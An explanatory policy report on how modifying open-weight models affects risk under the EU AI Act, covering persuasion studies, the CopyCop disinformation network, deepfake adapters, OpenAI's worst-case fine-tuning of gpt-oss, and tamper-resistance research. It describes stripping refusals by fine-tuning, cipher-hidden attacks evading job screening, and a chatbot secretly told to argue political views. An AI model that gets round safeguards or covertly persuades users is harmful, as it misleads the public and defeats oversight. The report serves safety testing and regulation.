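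The best evidence that new weights can make a model more persuasive is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two versions are the same size, so they attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, but they could not see what OpenAI had changed.

The table compares these methods with a larger training run and with prompting the model to use facts and evidence in its arguments. The last column shows the change in the share of the model's factual claims that were accurate.

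| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | +1.6 | +4.8 |
| Fine-tuning Llama on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Reward model choosing Llama's replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −5 to −28, depending on the commercial model |
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |

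The prompt worked as well as the reward model and needed no training. Giving the models a participant's initial views, and in some tests also the person's age, education and politics, raised the effect by only 0.4 points, much less than many people fear.

### How much compute the training used

The paper's supplement gives enough detail to work out the compute share of the supervised fine-tuning. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three passes through 9,270 conversations and cut each one off at 2,106 tokens, which makes at most 59 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion. The compute share is therefore at most

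59 million ÷ 15.6 trillion ≈ 4 millionths

They had already trained the same models on 100,000 ordinary conversations to turn them into chatbots. Including that stage raises the share to about 17 millionths, but their use of LoRA lowers it again. All this training combined would have needed to be at least 19,000 times larger to cross the one-third threshold.

The method that worked did not change Llama's weights, so Llama's compute share is zero. The extra computation took place during the conversations, when Llama wrote 12 replies instead of one, and a rule about training compute does not obviously cover it.

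The reward model is a modified version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published how much data it used to train the original. The researchers divided each conversation into shorter pieces and made several training examples from each piece, perhaps 2 million in all. At 2,000 tokens per example, a rough upper estimate for one pass through them is 4 billion tokens. That would be more than a third of GPT-4o's training only if OpenAI had used fewer than 12 billion tokens, and Meta used over a thousand times that many for Llama 3.1.

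Ten times as much training compute adds between 1.6 and 1.8 points, so the reward model's 2.3-point gain had about the same effect as a 20- to 30-fold increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues proposed this measure, called compute-equivalent gain, and the result falls within the range they found for other methods. It applies only to these Llama models. For the commercial models, the gain would be between two- and threefold.

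### Why the persuasive models were less accurate

Models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. On average, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked all 466,769 claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But prompting the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. In the 500 conversations where the combination of model, prompt and training was expected to have the largest effect, opinions moved by 15.9 points, and almost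 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of true ones. If so, training a model only to be persuasive may also make it less truthful, even if no one intends this and the training data contains no deliberate lies.

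### What CopyCop gained from a modified model

People have been fine-tuning language models on extreme political material for years. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, made by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion weights, on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. He used bots running the model to post thousands of messages on the same board. Hugging Face, which had hosted the model, then blocked access to it. The episode showed how easily one person could fine-tune and deploy such a model, but the bots were addressing people who already wrote similar posts.

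CopyCop is a more serious case because the network has state support and a political purpose. Recorded Future's Insikt Group says the network probably used two uncensored models, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. There is fairly good evidence that it ran a Llama model on its own server. Dougan spoke of an uncensored Llama model, and a French television interview showed his code calling Ollama, a program for running language models locally. An article on one of the fake news sites also included generated text giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 date that Insikt Group gives for Llama.

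The evidence for those two specific versions is weaker. Insikt Group chose them because they were the most popular uncensored versions on model-download sites. Models are often wrong about when their knowledge ends. Its report also calls the original model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. The only change the report describes is the removal of refusals. There is no public evidence that the network used a model fine-tuned to be persuasive.

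The network could also do much of this work before it switched to such models. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* reports that in early 2024 the network was already using prompts to rewrite mainstream news with a pro-Russian slant. It was then publishing over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Dougan's later figure of almost 90,000 would be a nearly fivefold increase, but it is his own boast, and a bigger server could explain the increase.

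The operators clearly gained independence, because no provider can monitor or cut off a copy of the model running on Dougan's server. That makes an operation harder to stop, even if the modified model writes no better than the original.

Producing articles also seems to have been easier than getting them noticed. Insikt Group found 35 new websites aimed at Americans, but only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or received any mention on social media. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news. Insikt Group thinks the rewritten articles are meant to make the sites look like real newspapers, so that a fabricated story seems more credible when it appears.

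The stories that spread relied on fake videos, forged documents and pro-Russian influencers who shared them. In one video, a supposed member of a Mexican cartel claimed that Ukraine was selling the cartel American weapons. Insikt Group considers the network's impact significant because such stories regularly attract a lot of engagement and have sometimes entered mainstream political debate. However, it does not measure how many people changed their minds, and the language model probably contributed little to the network's impact.

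### Persuasion without fine-tuning

Unmodified commercial models have also become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models used a version of the prompt to argue with facts. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000, but the models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more.

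They also did better than professional fundraisers. In one experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how fast they can write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. They were hardly more likely to accuse a partner of making things up when more of its claims were wrong.

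These results weaken the case that fine-tuning makes a persuasive model dangerous. A propagandist can get most of the effect with a paragraph of instructions, and needs a modified model mainly when a provider's safeguards block the request. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) likewise found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people.

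Much of the effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again between five and ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

### Reaching people outside an experiment

A persuasive chatbot can only change the minds of people who talk to it about politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies avoid this difficulty by assigning participants a persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a fair comparison with ordinary campaigning has to account for both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it.

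Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people in the United States to use it. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the topics. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

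After eight weeks, the users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views differ) in the direction the chatbot argued for. Another group used the chatbot without the secret instruction and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, this would correspond to a shift of 1 percentage point from the secret campaign and 21 from the open conversation. The 1-point shift on its own is too small to distinguish from zero.

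The chatbot had few chances to persuade users about basic income. It brought up the topic in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, they also added an economic news story and suggested questions to steer users towards it. Other political topics would probably offer fewer openings. Questions about abortion, for example, made up 0.04 percent of conversations.

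The rarity of the chatbot's arguments explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that among users who did receive them, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the openly persuasive chatbot. Longer or more frequent arguments would be easier to notice. Even though the arguments were short and rare, users rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

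The chatbot followed a prompt and had no training in persuasion, which Velez and colleagues list as a limitation. Fine-tuning might have made its arguments more convincing, but it would not have made users talk about economics more often. The largest gain that Hackenburg and colleagues reported for any kind of persuasion training was 51 percent. If the secret campaign's effect grew by that much, it would still be about 0.05 standard deviations, or a seventh of the effect of one open conversation.

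These limits apply most to a company that secretly adjusts a popular assistant. Someone who runs a modified model on social media or a messaging app can start political conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public. Neither they nor Velez and colleagues measured how many people would reply to a stranger's message and keep talking. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

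### Deepfakes of real people

The evidence of widespread misuse is much clearer for image models. A model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux turns a written description into a picture, and anyone can download its weights. It may be able to draw a famous actor but not a particular student. Once someone fine-tunes it on photographs of that student, it can place her likeness in any scene it is able to draw, including a sexual one.

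Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted how many such models people had shared publicly by the end of 2024. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, they found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" and judged that nearly all were for making realistic images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. At least 80 percent were LoRA adapters.

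Hawkins and colleagues then checked thousands of Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. They identified 2,083 that depicted real people, and 96 percent of these depicted women. About nine in ten were on Civitai. The release of Flux in August 2024 seems to have accelerated the trend. By December, 44 percent of the new Flux adapters they examined on Civitai were for making deepfakes.

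Some of the people depicted were not celebrities, despite the tag. More than a thousand variants had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Downloads were also spread across many variants. The 100 most popular accounted for less than a tenth of the total, and the rest averaged about 390 each.

Making one of these variants takes few images and little compute. Creators reported using as few as 20 photographs, and according to one online tutorial, training takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a home computer can have. Even an H100, a much faster chip, would perform fewer than 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 15 minutes at full speed. The lowest threshold at which someone who modifies a model could count as a provider under the Commission's guidelines is about 37,000 times higher.

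It is harder to tell how people used the variants. Almost 5,000 were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its site, so creators had a reason to be discreet. Its rules did not clearly prohibit models that could make such images, as long as the sample pictures were acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues found descriptions that hinted at using the variants this way, and one that openly mentioned training on sexual material.

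These figures measure supply. Someone who downloads a model may make no images with it or thousands, and the count leaves out models that people made for themselves or shared in private groups. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys that give some idea of the harm. In the United States, 15 percent of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and in the UK, 13 percent of teenagers had experienced one in some form. These percentages do not show which tools people used or how many of the images came from fine-tuned models.

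Two of the main doubts about AI disinformation do not apply to deepfakes. Prompting is a poor substitute for fine-tuning when the model wasn't trained on images of the victim. And a deepfake image can seriously harm the person in it even if it reaches only one classroom and convinces no one that it is real.

### Whether any of this is systemic risk

People who argue that fine-tuning for persuasion creates systemic risk usually cite volume, tailoring and low cost. Low cost has the best support, because a small open-weight model can become about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one with little extra computation. Volume is real too, but CopyCop's unused websites suggest that attention is harder to get than text. Tailoring has the least support, since personal details added less than half a point in the experiments.

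The AI Act also requires the risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The small Llama model with its reward model might have met this test in 2024, when GPT-4o was among the leaders, but it probably would not today. The unmodified models that Hackenburg and colleagues compared with debaters in 2026 had an average effect of 13.9 points, while the small Llama model's was about 9. The two studies used different issues and prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

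A modifier who trained one of today's strongest models to persuade people in long private conversations would come much closer to meeting the definition. The reward model produced small gains on commercial models, which is some reason to think such training would add little. But the reward model only chose among replies, and OpenAI's update to GPT-4o suggests that changing a model's weights can do more.

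Verified harm from a particular modified language model is still hard to find. CopyCop comes closest, but the exact model it used is uncertain and nobody has measured the operation's effect on readers. The scarcity of verified cases is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a model on a private server leaves few traces. Researchers learned about CopyCop's model partly because its operators published the model's mistakes and showed their code on television. They might never notice someone running a better model more carefully.

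Williams and colleagues list intimate image abuse, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers of general-purpose models that others can modify. The evidence here is strongest for intimate image abuse, but this harm doesn't fit the legal definition of systemic risk well. It violates fundamental rights and spreads easily, but it does not depend on the capabilities of the most advanced models. A hobbyist can do it with an old image model and a home computer. The EU has addressed it separately, by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

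## What the original provider can find out before release

The European Commission's one-third rule rests partly on the assumption, in paragraph 65 of its guidelines, that the original provider of a model with systemic risk "cannot reasonably foresee" the effect of a modification above the threshold. The guidelines do not state that the provider can foresee the effects of every smaller modification. But the rule works well only if that is roughly true, because below the threshold it leaves the assessment of systemic risk to the original provider alone.

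In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues considered how a provider might plan for later changes to its model. Under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, a change that the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification. To do the same for a general-purpose model, a provider would need a bound on the effects of later changes, such as a guarantee that fine-tuning with at most 10²⁰ FLOP cannot raise the model's score on some dangerous skill by more than five points. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that could supply such a bound, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. They explain that providers generally can't be sure of anticipating how a deep learning model will change before seeing the data it will learn from.

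Before release, a provider can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it fine-tunes its own model to be harmful and measures how dangerous the model becomes. The test can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out, because someone else may find better data or a better method.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with about 117 billion weights. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates give little idea of how dangerous other people could make a model by modifying it.

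The researchers wanted to know whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss up to the level that OpenAI calls "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, who could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then took four steps:

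1. They removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for answering unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. For biology, they trained the model to search the web and to answer specialist questions. They gave it extra practice in the skill where it was furthest behind experts, which was finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
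3. For cybersecurity, they trained another version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with access to a web browser and security software.
4. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and, in biology, human experts.

Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. For example, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the experts' level of about 20 percent.

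Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, and its Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about fine-tuned gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well, so OpenAI expected the release to add little danger.

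In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. The fine-tuned version scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues offer two explanations. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in the general skills involved.

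### How far to trust the result

The test took a lot of resources, and OpenAI asked outside experts from SecureBio and the evaluation group METR, along with the researcher Daniel Kang, to review its method. OpenAI discusses this choice in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes the review's narrow scope. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the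 fine-tuned model's scores but not how close they came to the High threshold.

OpenAI's conclusion about biology depends heavily on one skill, finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. METR points out that o3 had already exceeded the expert level on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests this skill. Partly in response to the reviewers, OpenAI wrote a second test of the skill using procedures that are not available online. All the models it tested, including fine-tuned gpt-oss, again scored below the expert level. That makes the result more convincing, but someone who later modified the model to improve this skill would remove much of the basis for OpenAI's conclusion.

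OpenAI's researchers may also have missed ways to make the model more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues concede that they used a fairly small set of training data and simple software for running the model. They did not try further pre-training on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

However, OpenAI imagined a strong attacker with a seven-figure budget. Pre-training gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a third of that time costs $1.4 million, which is within the attacker's budget. OpenAI was therefore trying to estimate the effects of an attack that could cross the one-third threshold, where the Commission thinks the original provider can no longer foresee the change in risk. The comparison is rough because OpenAI did not publish how much compute its own fine-tuning took, and because reinforcement learning uses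 much of its chip time to generate answers, which the Commission's narrow count may leave out.

The provider published this unusually thorough test even though gpt-oss itself was probably below the AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. Even at an H100's full speed, the same 2.1 million hours come to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The test covered only biology and cybersecurity, not harmful manipulation or loss of control, the other two risks that the EU's Code of Practice names. A similar test for manipulation would be much slower, because measuring persuasion requires human participants. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that found gains from a reward model needed tens of thousands of participants.

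OpenAI also relied on comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models, which it did not fine-tune. Those models would presumably have scored higher with the same training, so gpt-oss probably adds even less danger than the comparison suggests. But if developers judge each release only against existing models, and each release is slightly more capable than the best open-weight model available, dangerous abilities can spread a long way without any single release seeming important. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

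### Tests by other developers

Several organisations now recommend worst-case fine-tuning tests. The UK AI Security Institute lists them among the reasons for giving auditors full access to open-weight models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists performance after adversarial fine-tuning among the measurements developers should take before release.

Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has also endorsed such tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it produced with Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, describes them as a necessary step. The framework also advises developers to set lower capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because only the provider of a closed model can rely on filters and account checks to reduce some of the risk. The framework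 recommends practices but does not report test results.

It is hard to tell how many developers run these tests. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, says that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no duty to publish the results. It calls for tests of how well a model's safeguards resist removal before anyone releases its weights.

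The need for testing before release is growing as more capable models become available. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the news site Forkast. Forkast also reports that K3 helped with offensive hacking "without pushback" in an evaluation. Removing refusals changes little in a model that already complies, so a worst-case fine-tuning test would be useful mainly for finding out how much its skills could improve with further training.

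The size of such a model offers some protection. K3 is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, so holding it in memory would take at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Tse and colleagues therefore think that misuse of the largest open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced groups. This helps a provider decide which attackers to consider in its test, but one such group could publish a modified copy that others can run on rented chips.

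### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A provider can also try to make the results of fine-tuning more predictable. Adding knowledge to a model generally takes more training than removing a refusal, so a model that never learned dangerous information should be harder to misuse than one that learned it and was trained to refuse requests for it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the total. In another version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used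 for training. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than those trained on ordinary data on questions related to biological threats, and about as well on other subjects.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text in about 10,000 steps, and the filtered models resisted throughout. Earlier safeguards had given way within several hundred steps or fewer. The models had originally trained on 550 billion tokens, so the compute share of the attack was

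305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06 percent

This is about a six-hundredth of the one-third threshold, so the experiment provides no evidence about most of the range in which the Commission leaves the assessment to the original provider. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be the harder part. The collection they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material is fairly harmless. Dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

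The filtered models also gained no knowledge of biological threats when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same kind of fine-tuning quickly wore away the protection from circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. A provider that filters its data can thus be fairly confident that unrelated fine-tuning will not accidentally bring back the missing knowledge, but it cannot be as confident that refusals will survive.

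However, the filtered models could still answer the questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what it lacks. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues also think filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Filtering would do little to stop someone from modifying a model to write propaganda, which doesn't require rare facts.

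OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and also roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Perhaps half the data was still enough to learn the subject. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments were also much weaker than gpt-oss, and it remains uncertain how well strict filtering works in a model that can infer facts it has not read.

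### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to protect models that already have dangerous knowledge. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 methods and sorted them by their intended effect on an attacker. Some are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are meant to damage its general ability in the process, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

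Many of these methods rehearse an attack while the provider is still training the model. The software takes the current weights, fine-tunes a copy for harm for a few steps, and checks the result. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the provider minimises

loss = loss on refusals and ordinary tasks + λ × penalty after a simulated attack

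where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty might be high if the attacked copy has stopped refusing, or if it is still good at ordinary tasks. Either way, the software can rehearse only a limited attack. An attacker who has the weights can keep training past that point, and nothing in the model forces the protection to last.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the methods on four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three different learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six protected versions ended up almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

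Even a small increase counted toward the 72, so the average and the Llama result are better evidence than the fact that all 72 showed an increase. One method also kept harmfulness low in one of the four models, and in some runs the model became harmful only by losing general ability, which is what some of the methods intend. But the researchers used the simplest attack available, which was to train for longer. Even if every example had been 1,000 tokens long, the Llama run would have used less than two millionths of the model's pre-training compute. Zloczower and colleagues also cite an earlier study of two methods in which changing the random seed or the training data overturned the original claims.

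*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes locking a small part of the weights that is important for safety, for instance by encrypting it, and leaving the rest open for fine-tuning. Its analysis excludes attackers who remove, replace or retrain the locked part, on the grounds that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. A determined attacker might still find it worthwhile, particularly if the model is very capable.

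Providers can also use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a method that lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge while largely preserving its other abilities, but warns that a lower score does not prove the knowledge is gone. To find out whether unlearning or tamper resistance works, a provider therefore has to attack its own model, and for longer than it thinks an attacker would.

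### When fine-tuning runs on the provider's servers

A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service has less need to predict what customers will do, because it can screen their data and test each fine-tuned model. It can also limit fine-tuning to its weaker models or to customers whose identity it has checked.

Screening the data is the weakest of these measures when used alone. In 2023 Qi and colleagues got harmful examples past OpenAI's checks, and other researchers later made a model misaligned by fine-tuning it on harmless-looking sequences of numbers. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports better results with an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. The agent detected 56.2 percent of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. It could also detect attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher, which ordinary data screening misses.

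Whether that is good enough depends on how common attacks are. Suppose customers submit 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious. The agent would catch about 56 of those and also flag about 1,000 harmless jobs. Staff would need to review just over 1,000 jobs instead of 100,000, but only about one in 19 would be malicious, and 44 attacks would get through. If each attempt had the same independent chance of detection, an attacker who made three attempts would have about an 82 percent chance of evading detection at least once. Closing an account after the first detection would help, unless the attacker could open another.

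The agent has more trouble with harmless data that slightly weakens a model's safeguards, because such data may contain nothing suspicious. Running the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning is a more direct way to catch this, but it will miss changes that the tests do not measure. If the provider discovers a problem later, it can withdraw the altered model. The provider of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that this works only if users of the old one choose to switch.

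### What a provider can and cannot foresee

How well a provider can foresee a modification depends more on what the modifier is trying to do than on how much compute it takes. The provider of an open-weight model can be nearly certain that someone will remove the model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones, and people have already done it to many open models. The provider can also measure what the model can do without refusals. With a test like OpenAI's, it can estimate how far a skilled attacker could improve the model in a known area of danger, and its own training software and data may be better than the attacker's. None of this gives a firm upper limit, but the law requires only reasonable foresight.

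Side effects such as emergent misalignment are much harder to predict, because the original provider usually never sees the data that causes them. It could fine-tune its model on a wide range of ordinary business datasets to estimate how often fine-tuning accidentally weakens safeguards, but it could not predict which companies would have this problem.

A test before release also covers only the methods known at the time. Before late 2024, for example, a developer would have had little reason to check whether 1,000 worked solutions could turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, as they did in the s1 experiment. The provider can repeat its test as methods improve, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already released.

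Attackers can also use other providers' models. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers took open-weight models that did not refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on a stronger closed model's answers to harmless-looking scientific questions. This made the open-weight models better at harmful tasks. The closed model's provider would have seen only harmless-looking requests, and the open-weight model's provider would have seen nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

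The outside reviewers of gpt-oss also recommended estimating what someone could achieve by using a closed model and turning to gpt-oss whenever the closed model refused. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in its tests, so it would have learned little from the combined score. The objection is fair, but it leaves the risk from combining models unmeasured.

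Modifiers can also build on one another's work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker with a small budget could start from that version, which might already be much better at biology than anything OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's test did not cover this case. If the retraining used less than a third of the compute used to train gpt-oss, the start-up would not count as a provider under the one-third rule.

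## Who is responsible when no threshold is crossed

Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights. EU law presumes that the model has systemic risk because its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone else downloads it and fine-tunes it for disinformation, using propaganda articles and conversations that changed people's political opinions. This takes 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the original training compute and far below the one-third threshold. The modifier uploads the new weights to a public hub under a new name. A political operator then uses them to run fake news sites and chatbots aimed at voters in the EU.

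The hub that hosts a model is probably not its provider. An example in the European Commission's guidelines treats the developer who uploads the model as the provider, rather than the hub. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the hub to deal with reports of illegal content, but a lot of disinformation is legal. That leaves the original provider, the modifier and the operator as the parties who could be responsible.

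### What the original provider must do

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission interprets this as a continuous duty over the model's whole lifecycle, which begins with the main pre-training run and includes the time the model is on the market and in use. The provider in the example must therefore keep assessing and reducing the risk after release.

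Article 55 does not mention fine-tuning by other people, but the Code of Practice does. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. The table lists the measures that matter most in the example.

| Measure | What signatories commit to | What it could mean in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Monitoring the model after release, for instance by collecting information about "breaches of the model's use restrictions" | Looking for altered copies on public hubs |
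| 4.1 | Leaving a safety margin for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | Assuming that someone will remove the refusals |
| 5.1 | Safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" | Fine-tuning the model for harm before release |
| 7.2 | Telling the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, under what "reasonably foreseeable conditions" the case for release would fail | Naming fine-tuning for manipulation as one such condition |
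| 7.6 | Updating that report when something has "materially undermined" the case for release | Reassessing the model once the altered copy appears |
| 9.1 | Helping "downstream modifiers" and others to report serious incidents | Publishing a contact point |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the Code also requires a signatory's tests to match the capabilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The appendix gives fine-tuning as one example of how to do this. This comes close to requiring a worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's, but a signatory could argue that other methods bring out the same capabilities.

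Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must also develop scenarios of how each risk could arise. A provider that publishes its weights would struggle to justify omitting a scenario in which someone fine-tunes the model for propaganda.

Measure 5.1 is difficult to meet with open weights, because no known safeguard reliably survives determined fine-tuning. The measure lets signatories take their release strategy into account, and the Code lists withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard. A provider that wants to publish the weights would therefore need to show that the risk is acceptable even without the model's refusals. If it cannot, Measure 4.2 commits it not to proceed until the risk is acceptable.

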